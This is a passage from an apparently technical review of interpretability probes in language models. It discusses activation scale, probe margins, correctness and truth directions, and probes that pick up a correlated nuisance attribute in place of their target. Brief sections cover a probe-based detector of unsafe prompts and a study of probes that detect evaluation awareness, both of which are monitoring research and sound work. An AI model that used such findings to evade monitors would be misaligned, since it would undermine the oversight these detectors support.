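OLMo's root-mean-square (RMS) activation, roughly the typical size of one coordinate, grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Margins grow with the activations, as in the earlier rescaling example, so late layers would appear more robust even if they represented moral words no better than early ones.

To correct for differences in activation scale, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer at every checkpoint to an RMS of 1, retrained the probes and added noise on the new scale. Before rescaling, late layers tolerated 14.7 times as much noise as early layers at step 10,000 and 7.1 times as much at step 36,000. After rescaling, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. The remaining difference may not be a real difference in robustness, because layers also differ in how unevenly their activations spread across dimensions.

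Rescaling also removes most of the fall during training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mean critical noise went from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units but from 13.8 to 15.0 after rescaling, so the activations must have shrunk over this period. Relative to activation size, the margins for moral words stopped changing at about the same time as accuracy, although averages over such widely spaced noise levels could hide modest changes.

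Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless says the confound affects only comparisons between layers, and recommends raw critical noise for comparisons within one layer, including those between checkpoints. The results don't support that advice. Raw critical noise fell in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the fall, which could not have happened if each layer had kept a constant scale. In a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, raw critical noise rose from 5.29 at step 353,000 to 6.19 at step 1.4 million. Without rescaled figures, we can't tell whether its margins grew or only its activations did.

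### The same accuracy after three kinds of fine-tuning

The paper's best evidence for fragility comes from a smaller experiment. Reblitz-Richardson continued training three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's prose as a control.

| Further training on | Peak accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers |
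|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Darwin | 0.750 | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |
| Repetitive moral statements | 0.750 | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |

Accuracy was far below its ceiling, so it was not saturated, but it still showed no difference between models. Scores of 0.740 and 0.750 match 71 and 72 correct answers out of 96 sentences, a fifth of the dataset, so the gap is probably a single correct answer.

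The critical noise values are also coarse. This experiment used only five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10), and any layer that survived the highest level received a 10. A layer that would fail at 3.1 therefore gets the same score as one that would fail at 50. The three means in the table are exactly what they would be if every fragile layer scored 3 and every other layer scored 10. In that case, the entire difference between the fables and the moral statements would come from four layers scoring 10 rather than 3.

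A later addition to the paper removes this problem by calculating critical noise directly from the margins. The model trained on moral statements was still the most fragile, with a critical noise of 2.90, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two. Its activations were about 10 per cent smaller on average, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the calculation after rescaling and got 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87.

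Reblitz-Richardson reports that rescaling removes about two thirds of the gap, but that figure compares differences measured in different units. In relative terms, the model trained on moral statements scored 29 to 37 per cent lower than the others before rescaling and 22 to 27 per cent lower after it, so most of the relative gap remains. The statistical evidence is weak, though, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rescaled difference between the fables and the moral statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91 and can't account for variation between fine-tuning runs.

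The proposed explanation is that the model memorised the templates in the moral statements and came to rely on narrow features with small margins. Consistent with this, training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for the moral statements, compared with 4.3 to 4.0 for the fables. But the experiment did not include a corpus of equally repetitive sentences without moral content, so repetition alone could have caused the effect.

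### Moral words or moral meaning

A classifier given only the words a sentence contains scores 86 per cent on the original pairs. The probe's 95 per cent is therefore mainly evidence that OLMo distinguishes morally loaded from neutral vocabulary, as Reblitz-Richardson accepts.

To test whether the probes detect more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 further pairs that keep the main verb and change one or two milder words. One pair contrasts lying to one's parents to *protect* a younger brother with lying to *humiliate* him. Another contrasts giving bread to a *hungry* stranger with giving it to a *wealthy* one. The word-only classifier scores 63 per cent on these pairs. The probes' mean accuracy passed 70 per cent at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the original pairs, and reached 77 per cent by step 36,000. After accuracy had levelled off, critical noise again fell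 in raw units, from 6.6 to 1.8, but the rescaled values rose from 4.1 to 5.9.

The later onset is weak evidence that moral meaning develops after moral vocabulary, because across four datasets, including one on sentiment and one on grammar, the probes succeeded earlier wherever the word-only baseline was higher. Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on a transfer test. Each pair changes the motive, target, consequence or role. Probes trained on three of these four constructions and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8 per cent on the fully trained model, compared with 59.8 per cent for the word-only classifier.

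That rules out memorising individual words, but it doesn't show that the model combines words into a moral judgement. The word-only classifier treats *safe* and *innocent* as unrelated symbols. A language model's word vectors place words with similar meanings near each other, so a probe could learn from some pairs that pleasant words go with the moral sentence and apply that rule to words it has never seen. Pairs such as *hungry* and *wealthy* count against a rule this simple. A probe on averaged word vectors, which capture similarity of meaning but not context, would be a fairer baseline.

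### Python keywords: accuracy at 0.999

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found another case of saturated accuracy in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model. The probes distinguished a Python word used in its normal role, such as *for* opening a loop, from the same word elsewhere, such as inside a comment. Because both classes contain the same word, the probe can't succeed by identifying it. The medians below cover 164 such constructs, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test of 16.

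| Training tokens seen | Median accuracy | Median margin | Extra loss after removing selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.653 | 3.2 | not measured |
| 4.19 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 | 0.06 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.999 | 14.8 | 0.40 |

The margin rose between the first two trained checkpoints for 128 of the 164 constructs and then fell for 149. This pattern is too consistent to be chance, but a change in scale would also move most constructs together. Wilam gives the margin "in the probe's own units", so it can change with the size of the activations or of the probe's weights. Scale certainly changed in this model. The average response to a construct shrank in raw units for 148 of 169 constructs, but grew for 144 of them when Wilam measured it relative to each neuron's ordinary variation.

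Instead of a probe, Wilam uses a calibrated concept profile, which gives one number for each of the model's 147,456 neurons. This number is the neuron's average activation when the word has its usual function minus its average when the word appears elsewhere, in units of the spread of that neuron's activations on ordinary code at similar positions. Wilam generates the prompts twice from the same distribution and compares the two profiles to measure how much the numbers vary by chance.

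The profile identifies individual neurons, unlike a probe's margin, so Wilam could remove them. The last column of the table shows how much more the model's loss rose when Wilam set the top 5 per cent of neurons for a construct to zero than when Wilam did the same to random sets of equal size. Wilam measured the loss where Python's grammar fixes the next token. A rise of 0.40 means that the model typically gives the correct token about two thirds of its previous probability. The effect appears to grow long after probe accuracy reaches its ceiling, although the intervals for the last two checkpoints (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70) overlap heavily.

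This is evidence that the neurons affect the model's predictions, and neither accuracy nor margin could provide it. The evidence for intervention specificity is weaker. The selected neurons are concentrated among those that respond to many constructs, and random sets contain fewer of these, so removing the selected neurons may damage the model's handling of code in general. Reweighting the mix of prompts also shifted the profile by more than twice the chance variation.

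### Where the loss is sensitive

Concept Energy, which Wang and colleagues tracked alongside selectivity in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, measures whether the training loss is sensitive to the directions that a probe uses. Wang and colleagues first take the subspace spanned by the probe's weights, which is a single direction for a numerical property and 15 dimensions for their 16 part-of-speech tags. They then compute the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, at several positions in 1,000 texts. The share of the squared gradient that falls within the subspace is

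π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would capture k/d on average. Concept Energy compares the real probe with a control probe trained on random labels:

Concept Energy = log₂(π_real / (k/d)) − log₂(π_control / (k/d))

If both subspaces have the same number of dimensions, this is log₂(π_real / π_control), and a value of 1 means the real probe's subspace captures twice as large a share of the gradient. The measure also avoids the scale confound, because if a layer's activations grow and the later weights compensate, all the gradients shrink by the same factor, and that factor cancels in π.

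The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability (here, selectivity) for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. Part of speech was an exception in both models. The peak coincided with the rise in the smaller model and came slightly after it in the larger one.

The ordering depends on which event is used. About 45 per cent of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, and using the first peak favours an early date. The counts fall to 8 and 7 if the highest peak is used, and to 4 in both models if the event is the point at which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated. These results therefore do not firmly support the general claim that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept before probes can read it.

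The curves show that sensitivity and decodability can develop differently. Concept Energy for most word-class and meaning-related properties peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined, while decodability stayed high. Concept Energy for word frequency fell and then rose again late in training. Wang and colleagues caution that none of this shows the model uses a concept. Decodability of whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest at around step 300, but the model's preference for the correct verb form improved fastest at around step 1,400.

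### Margins as a detector of unsafe prompts

If margins contain information that accuracy misses, they might also make a better detector. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested this on prompts that ask a model for harmful content, using nine models and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed three margin-like scores: one from a linear probe, one from the distances to the two class centroids, and one from the distances to the nearest training examples. They then trained a classifier on 39 numbers that summarise how these scores change across layers, such as the final score and the share of layers where the score falls on the unsafe side.

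| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the final layer | 0.933 |
| Linear probe on the best single layer | 0.941 |
| Linear probe scores from all layers, combined directly | 0.954 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 |

Geometry-Lite improves on a final-layer probe, but nearly all of the gain comes from using every layer. Combining the raw probe scores, without summarising their geometry, works about as well. This is expected, because AUROC already measures how well signed distance from the boundary ranks the examples, so a single probe's margin adds nothing to the ranking. The gain is larger when false alarms must be rare. With 5 per cent of safe prompts flagged, Geometry-Lite caught 75.0 per cent of unsafe ones, compared with 74.7 per cent for the combined probes and 68.6 per cent for the best single-layer probe.

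Sim and Park also looked at which parts of the summary mattered. Features describing where the scores lie relative to the boundary reached 0.954 on their own, compared with 0.900 for features describing how the scores change from layer to layer.

Large margins on the training benchmarks did not carry over well to new ones. Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. When they held out one of the three hardest, the centroid scores alone had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.825 for the linear probe scores and 0.821 for the full method. The centroid scores had been the weakest on familiar benchmarks. The gap between safe and unsafe prompts, relative to their spread, fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the linear probes but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the centroids. Part of the linear probes' drop is probably ordinary overfitting, because Sim and Park measured the 2.80 on the same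 examples they used to fit the probes.

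## Correct and incorrect answers: class separation and probe direction against accuracy

Probes can often predict from a language model's activations whether an answer to a factual question is correct. Researchers take this as evidence that models encode whether an answer is correct. Some use geometry to support this claim, pointing to layers where the activations for correct and incorrect answers are far apart. Others use it to limit the claim, pointing to probe directions that change from one task to the next.

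### Separation that peaks before the model has computed anything

Aiersilan's hallucination study measured probe AUROC and the separation ratio at every layer, for three models and four datasets of 400 items each. The answers came from the benchmarks, so the probes tested whether a model's activations distinguish correct from incorrect text it reads. Scores tend to be lower when models write their own answers. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 in that setting, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 in Aiersilan's study.

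For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the linear probe peaks at 0.914 at block 13, and a small neural network reaches the same score at block 14. The separation ratio rises through the early blocks, then levels off, and peaks at block 14. Aiersilan writes in the main text that every model and dataset behaves this way, but an appendix listing the block with the highest ratio for each case contradicts this.

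| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 14 / 13 | 0 / 16 | 19 / 19 |
| HaluEval | 32 / 15 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 19 |
| FEVER | 0 / 17 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 20 |
| Synthetic facts | 12 / 32 | 14 / 18 | 18 / 17 |

*Block where the separation ratio peaks / block where the linear probe's AUROC peaks.*

In six of the 12 cases, the separation ratio peaks at block 0, and the probe does best 14 to 20 blocks later. The ratio might start high, fall, and then climb to a lower plateau, which would explain why the curves look similar in the middle of the network. If so, the ratio doesn't track AUROC and would be a poor guide to where to put a probe.

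Block 0 is the input embedding, where the activation at an answer's last token is just that token's vector, regardless of the question. The ratio at this block can therefore only reflect which tokens the answers end with. Aiersilan also attributes these early peaks to token identity and notes that the two classes overlap heavily in plots of block 0.

A small difference in final tokens can produce a high separation ratio. Suppose every answer ends in either a full stop or one other token, and that 95 per cent of correct answers and 85 per cent of incorrect ones end in a full stop. If the two token vectors are a distance D apart, the centroids are 0.1D apart, and the average distance of a point from its own centroid is 0.175D. The separation ratio is therefore 0.57, more than four times the ratio for the two Gaussian clouds in 1,000 dimensions. But the final token gives an AUROC of 0.55, compared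 with 0.998 for the clouds. The ratio is high because most points in each class coincide, which makes the spread small.

The synthetic dataset fits this explanation. Its wrong answers seem to be right answers to other questions, such as Berlin for the capital of France, so it should be hard to judge correctness from the last token alone. Separation on this dataset peaks between blocks 12 and 18 in all three models.

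### Growing distance and falling accuracy in Gemma

Distance and accuracy can also move in opposite directions as depth increases. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) found this for a different concept, whether a sentence is idiomatic ("bite the bullet") or conventional ("the dog is outside"). They used 20 sentences of each kind and two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B-PT. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and kept the 15 dimensions that contributed most to the leading principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They trained a linear probe on those 15 dimensions and measured the distance between the centroids of the two classes.

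In Llama, accuracy and distance both rose with depth, with accuracy reaching 97.5 per cent in the later layers. In Gemma, accuracy fell from a high of 85 per cent at the input to near chance at the last layer, while the distance grew until layer 25 and then dropped sharply at the output. The paper's introduction says both measures weaken with depth in Gemma, but its results section and plots show the distance growing.

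Bollepally and colleagues suggest that Gemma's deeper layers still contain the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The growing distance between the centroids is not evidence for this, because a linear probe can use that distance. If the distance were large relative to the spread along the line between the centroids, a probe pointing along that line would succeed, so the spread has probably grown too.

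If activations grew, the distance between the centroids and the spread would increase by the same factor. The distance would increase even if the two kinds of sentence did not differ, because the averages of two random samples never coincide exactly. With 20 sentences per class and 15 dimensions, each with standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance between the centroids is 15 × σ² × (1/20 + 1/20), or 1.5σ². The centroids would then lie about 1.2σ apart by chance, and this distance would grow with σ.

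Scale is therefore a plausible explanation for the growing distance, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Bollepally and colleagues don't report the size or spread of activations at each layer, and they average their one scale-free measure over all layers. The drop at the output is consistent with this explanation, since the standard implementation of Gemma normalises activations just before returning the last layer.

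Scale alone would not lower accuracy. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose dimensions. They kept the 15 of Gemma's 1,152 dimensions that varied most, a different set at each layer. If the information about idioms lies in the other dimensions, the probe could not use it.

### A feature can matter and still take up little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs: an easy one, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each network reported both perfectly on held-out data, but the two features explained very unequal shares of the variance in the last hidden layer.

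In *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the hidden layer and the hard one about 5 per cent. The output layer reads each feature from this hidden layer with one linear classification, so the gap does not reflect a difference in their roles.

If a feature explains a share R² of the total variance, its class separation, measured as the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, is R²/(1 − R²). This ratio is at least 1 for the easy feature and about 0.05 for the hard one, even though the network classifies both without error.

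The easy feature accounts for more of the variance than the hard one partly because networks learn it almost at once. Its share keeps growing long afterward, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises because a network can build a nonlinear feature from different intermediate steps, which spread the feature's variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern formed from its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

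They also checked that the network used both representations. Adding or subtracting the average difference between a feature's two classes flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test example. Its answers about the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. A smaller change was enough to flip answers about the hard feature, as expected if its classes lie closer together.

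The bias has exceptions. In one experiment on image networks with residual connections, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of optimiser and dropout also slightly favoured the hard feature. All of these were small networks with known tasks. The results show that weak class separation is no evidence against a language model using a representation of correctness, but they don't show that a model does use one.

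### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

Many papers illustrate class separation by projecting activations onto their first two principal components. These components capture the most variance, so they can omit a feature that the network computes perfectly. In Lampinen and colleagues' plots, the points form two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature is not visible. When they kept only two components of one network's hidden layer, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. It took at least four components to exceed chance on the hard feature. A t-SNE plot, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together instead of preserving variance, showed the hard feature somewhat better but also obscured it once the network had to learn enough easy features.

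Hu and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning models on question answering makes their errors easier to detect. In two-component plots, correct and incorrect answers were no more clearly separated after fine-tuning than before, and sometimes less so. Because two components capture only a small part of the variance, the researchers don't take the plots as evidence that the answers are inseparable, and they rely on probes trained on the full activations.

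Those probes gave mixed results. Three efficient fine-tuning methods raised the best-layer AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA from 0.809 to between 0.850 and 0.864. On NQ-Open, another question set, it fell for all three models with all three methods.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) measured how far a probe's AUROC falls when it is restricted to a few high-variance directions. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word matched the answer's correctness. For Gemma-2-2b on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.759 with all 2,304 dimensions, 0.744 with the top 256 directions and 0.585 with the top two.

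If two classes separate clearly in a principal-component plot, that is still positive evidence, since a linear probe on the two plotted coordinates would also separate them. Overlap in the plot is much less informative, because the classes may separate along a direction it leaves out.

### An accurate probe for every task, pointing a different way

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared probe directions across seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They had their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the questions and another language model judge the answers, then trained a separate linear probe for each set.

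The probes worked on their own tasks, but most did much worse on the others. Probes for three sets of factual questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and the highest, above 0.7, was between two of the factual sets, TriviaQA and NQ. When the researchers restricted the probes to a small number of dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of the dimensions they used.

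"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for cosines just below 0.5, which correspond to angles of about 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports correctness directions that are closer to orthogonal, with no pair in Llama-3.1-8B having a cosine above 0.10 in absolute value for three other question sets.

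These findings are evidence against a single truth direction that a researcher could find on one task and use on all the others. Correctness could still be encoded, since a probe can decode it on each task. The model could even encode it the same way for every task, because a probe's direction also depends on what else varies in its training data.

Suppose that on two tasks, correct answers differ from incorrect ones by the same shift, 2 units along each of two axes. On task A, the noise has variance 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second, and on task B the variances are swapped. The best linear probe weights each axis by the shift divided by the variance, which gives directions proportional to (9, 1) for A and (1, 9) for B, with a cosine of 0.22 between them. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.93 on its own task and 0.70 on the other, even though correctness has the same effect on the activations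 in both.

A nuisance attribute can change the direction that joins the two centroids, although differences in noise do not. If correct answers are shorter on one task and more formal on another, this direction will tilt toward length on the first task and formality on the second. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* therefore goes too far in arguing that a single generic concept of correctness would make all the directions strongly aligned.

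### Why the ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly

In Azizian and colleagues' results, the cosine between two probes explains only 35 per cent of the variance in the AUROC lost in transfer, though the researchers describe the difference in direction as the cause of the loss. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. Their activations from Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. Probe weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect any score but count fully in the cosine. The variance-weighted cosine from the two-cloud example explained 98 per cent of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

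The ordinary cosine between two probes is the same whichever comes first, so it also can't explain why a probe transfers from one dataset to another but not the reverse. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes for an error-detection signal on TriviaQA and on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The MNLI probe reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA probe reached only 0.587 on MNLI.

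*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two probe directions was 0.08. The paper concludes that the signal is present but lies in a different direction. However, nearly perpendicular directions would suggest a score near 0.5, so a score of 0.18 means that the TruthfulQA probe relied on a feature whose relationship to correctness was reversed in HaluEval.

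### Does joint training find a shared direction?

Perpendicular directions can separate the same true and false statements. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on several kinds of true and false statements together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. This procedure makes the directions perpendicular to one another, and the first five all classified every kind of statement accurately. After removing the general directions, the researchers found others that worked for one kind of statement and were near chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

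A probe can succeed on every task in its training mix even if the tasks share no concept. Suppose correctness on task A shifts activations only along one axis, correctness on task B shifts them only along another, and neither task's data vary along the other's axis. A probe that adds the two axes together would work perfectly on both tasks. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility, which could also explain why Azizian and colleagues' jointly trained probe did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes and about as well as a probe made by summing their weights.

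A stronger test is to leave one task out of training. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 AUROC on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, but barely raised it in three older GPT-2 models. Azizian and colleagues ran a similar test with six training tasks, and performance dropped sharply on every task left out. The results could conflict because Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, whereas Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the benchmarks, or because Azizian and colleagues used more varied tasks, including arithmetic.

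Bhandari and colleagues tried to improve transfer by removing shortcuts such as answer length. They appended "True" or "False" to answers and labeled each example by whether the appended word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each received both labels equally often, so length alone could not predict the label. Probes trained this way on TriviaQA beat conventional ones in five of six tests on new datasets. On HaluEval, for example, their AUROC for Gemma-2-2b was 0.745, compared with 0.654 for conventional probes.

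The improvement is consistent with shortcuts causing probe directions to diverge, but the design doesn't rule shortcuts out. The label is an exclusive-or of correctness and the appended word, and the probes in this comparison were nonlinear, so they could combine the appended word with answer length as easily as with correctness. The exclusive-or pattern may also explain why they beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on TriviaQA, so that gap is not good evidence that correctness has a nonlinear representation. Bhandari and colleagues also acknowledge that the two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, which could affect transfer.

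## Probes and clusters that follow a correlated attribute

Accuracy and geometry can agree and still be misleading. If a nuisance attribute predicts the label in every example, it can produce perfect probe accuracy and well-separated clusters whether or not the model represents the concept. Sahoo and colleagues argue that this happened in their study of reasoning types. As noted earlier, their main control can't show this because it removed the labels along with the format.

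### Three clean clusters

The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, from αNLI. At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, the probe made no errors on held-out questions, and the geometry also seemed to distinguish the three types. A two-dimensional plot showed three separate clusters, and fewer than 1.5 per cent of points were close enough to another type's points to count as inside its region.

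A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100 per cent, as one would expect when the two sets of labels are identical.

In the control that brought accuracy down to chance, the researchers used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict each activation from the format features, including the benchmark. They then subtracted the prediction from the activation and trained new probes on what remained.

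### A control with only one possible result

If the regression's inputs identify which benchmark a question comes from, it can predict the average activation for that benchmark. Subtracting the prediction moves all three centroids to the same point, apart from a small remainder that the penalty leaves. At zero weights, the slope of a logistic probe's loss depends only on the differences between the centroids, so it is zero when they coincide. Because the loss is convex, zero weights then minimize it, and the probe does no better than guessing without the activations, even if the model has a dedicated direction for each type of reasoning.

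Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) divides what a classifier can use into true signal, which is related to the target but not to the confound, and confounded signal, which is related to both. Regressing out the confound removes all of the confounded signal. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts a person's gender from brain structure, and the confound is brain size. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.63 with gender, so it accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in the gender labels. In the reasoning data, the benchmark accounts for all of the variance in the labels.

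Snoek and colleagues also found that regressing out a confound across the whole dataset before cross-validation can push accuracy below chance. Fitting the regression separately within each training fold fixed this. That fix would not have helped here, because regressing out a confound identical to the label leaves no true signal.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest regressing out only option count and response length in future work. That would be a fairer test, but the benchmarks would still differ in vocabulary and subject matter. When they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options per question, the probe's accuracy remained nearly perfect, which differences in either vocabulary or reasoning type could explain.

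Another of their controls seems to contain an error. They report that a classifier given only the number of options scores 33.3 per cent, which is chance, yet they say this confirms that option count is easy to exploit. αNLI has two options per question and the other benchmarks have four, so a classifier could score 66.7 per cent by identifying every αNLI question and guessing one of the others for all the rest. One would expect a score of exactly 33.3 per cent if the input had been the same for every question.

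### How much the steering test could detect

The researchers offer two further pieces of evidence that the model doesn't reason differently on the three benchmarks. One is the steering experiment, in which 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. That gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. The targeted direction had to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048.

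With at most 15 questions, the targeted direction could have a large effect and still fail to beat all 20 random directions. Suppose a random direction corrects each question with probability 0.317, the average in the experiment, and the targeted direction corrects each with probability 0.6, all independently. The targeted direction would beat all 20 random ones only about 56 per cent of the time. If its probability were 0.5, it would do so about 29 per cent of the time.

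Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the model's reasoning changed, because a model can reason differently without getting more answers right. In a related test, the researchers added two steering vectors at once, each toward a different type of reasoning. The output became incoherent every time, but pairs of random vectors had the same effect, so the test could not reveal any difference between steering and random vectors.

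The other evidence comes from the model's written answers. The researchers assigned each answer to whichever of three descriptions of reasoning it most resembled. The assignment matched the intended type 42.5 per cent of the time, which they call only marginally above the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. But if they classified all 750 answers, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the result is more than five standard errors above chance. They had said in advance that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. Shared vocabulary could also explain the agreement, so this result doesn't settle whether the model does.

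### Breaking the correlation in the data

A better design varies the concept and the nuisance attribute independently. For reasoning types, that could mean writing deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same facts in the same layout.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes for correct answers. If a dataset mixes easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about events after it, a probe can predict correctness by detecting recent dates. The study adds obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong, and tests the probe only on pre-cutoff questions. It also trains a classifier on features of the question text, such as year, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's accuracy above the classifier's. On the three reasoning benchmarks, such a classifier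 would probably have scored close to 100 per cent.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format of prompts independently of their purpose. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests labelled 94.5 per cent of user requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. When the training data included both formats in both classes, the figure fell to 7.2 per cent. But all the user requests came from one collection, so the improved probe may partly be detecting features of that collection.

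### Why a perfect AUROC allows a mixture

The correlation need not be perfect to cause trouble. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, starts from a target T and a nuisance N, each either 0 or 1, and two possible probe scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, an example with T = 1 scores either 1 or 1 + α, and an example with T = 0 scores either 0 or α. Since α is below 1, every positive example scores above every negative one, and both s₁ and s₂ have an AUROC of 1. But changing N alone shifts s₂ by α and leaves s₁ unchanged.

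Learning the mixture can help a probe classify its training data when T and N are correlated there. Suppose the target shifts activations by u and the nuisance shifts them by v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. If N matches T in 90 per cent of examples, then N is 1 for 90 per cent of positives and 10 per cent of negatives, so the vector from the negative centroid to the positive one is u + 0.8v. The output of a probe with this direction changes by 1 when only the target changes and by 0.8 when only the nuisance does. In a noisy simulation of this setup, Klein found that the nuisance figure was about 0.75 instead of 0.8 for every kind of standard probe.

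### Editing only the nuisance

Klein then tested real activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using restaurant reviews, biographies of surgeons and nurses, and Amazon product reviews. In each setting, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes, varying the layer, training method and penalty strength. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of training examples.

To measure what the probes responded to, Klein used pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. In the restaurant reviews, human writers had changed the opinion of the food and left the opinion of the service alone. In the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In the product reviews, it added or removed either a reference to the writer or a negation, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein kept only the edits that two language models both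 accepted, which ranged from 41 per cent of the edits to the restaurant reviews to 93 per cent of those to the biographies.

Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after such an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edits have no net effect on the score, and a value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the class does. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

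| Target / nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Best AUROC, Gemma | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment / food sentiment | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.979 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.998 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review / negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.994 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review / first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.994 | 0.06–0.25 |

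In the restaurant reviews, changing only the writer's opinion of the food moved Qwen's "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the distance between good and bad service. The same probes had an excellent AUROC because food and service opinions usually agreed in the test data too.

The probes also responded to changes in service, as they should. Among those within 0.01 of the best AUROC, changing the service opinion moved the score by 84 to 119 per cent of the class gap. So showing that a probe responds to its target isn't evidence that it ignores everything else.

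Choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably avoid the nuisance. Across competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive, to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies, where they tended to be more sensitive. Many of the 70 probes are near-duplicates, so the exact correlations matter less than the change of sign.

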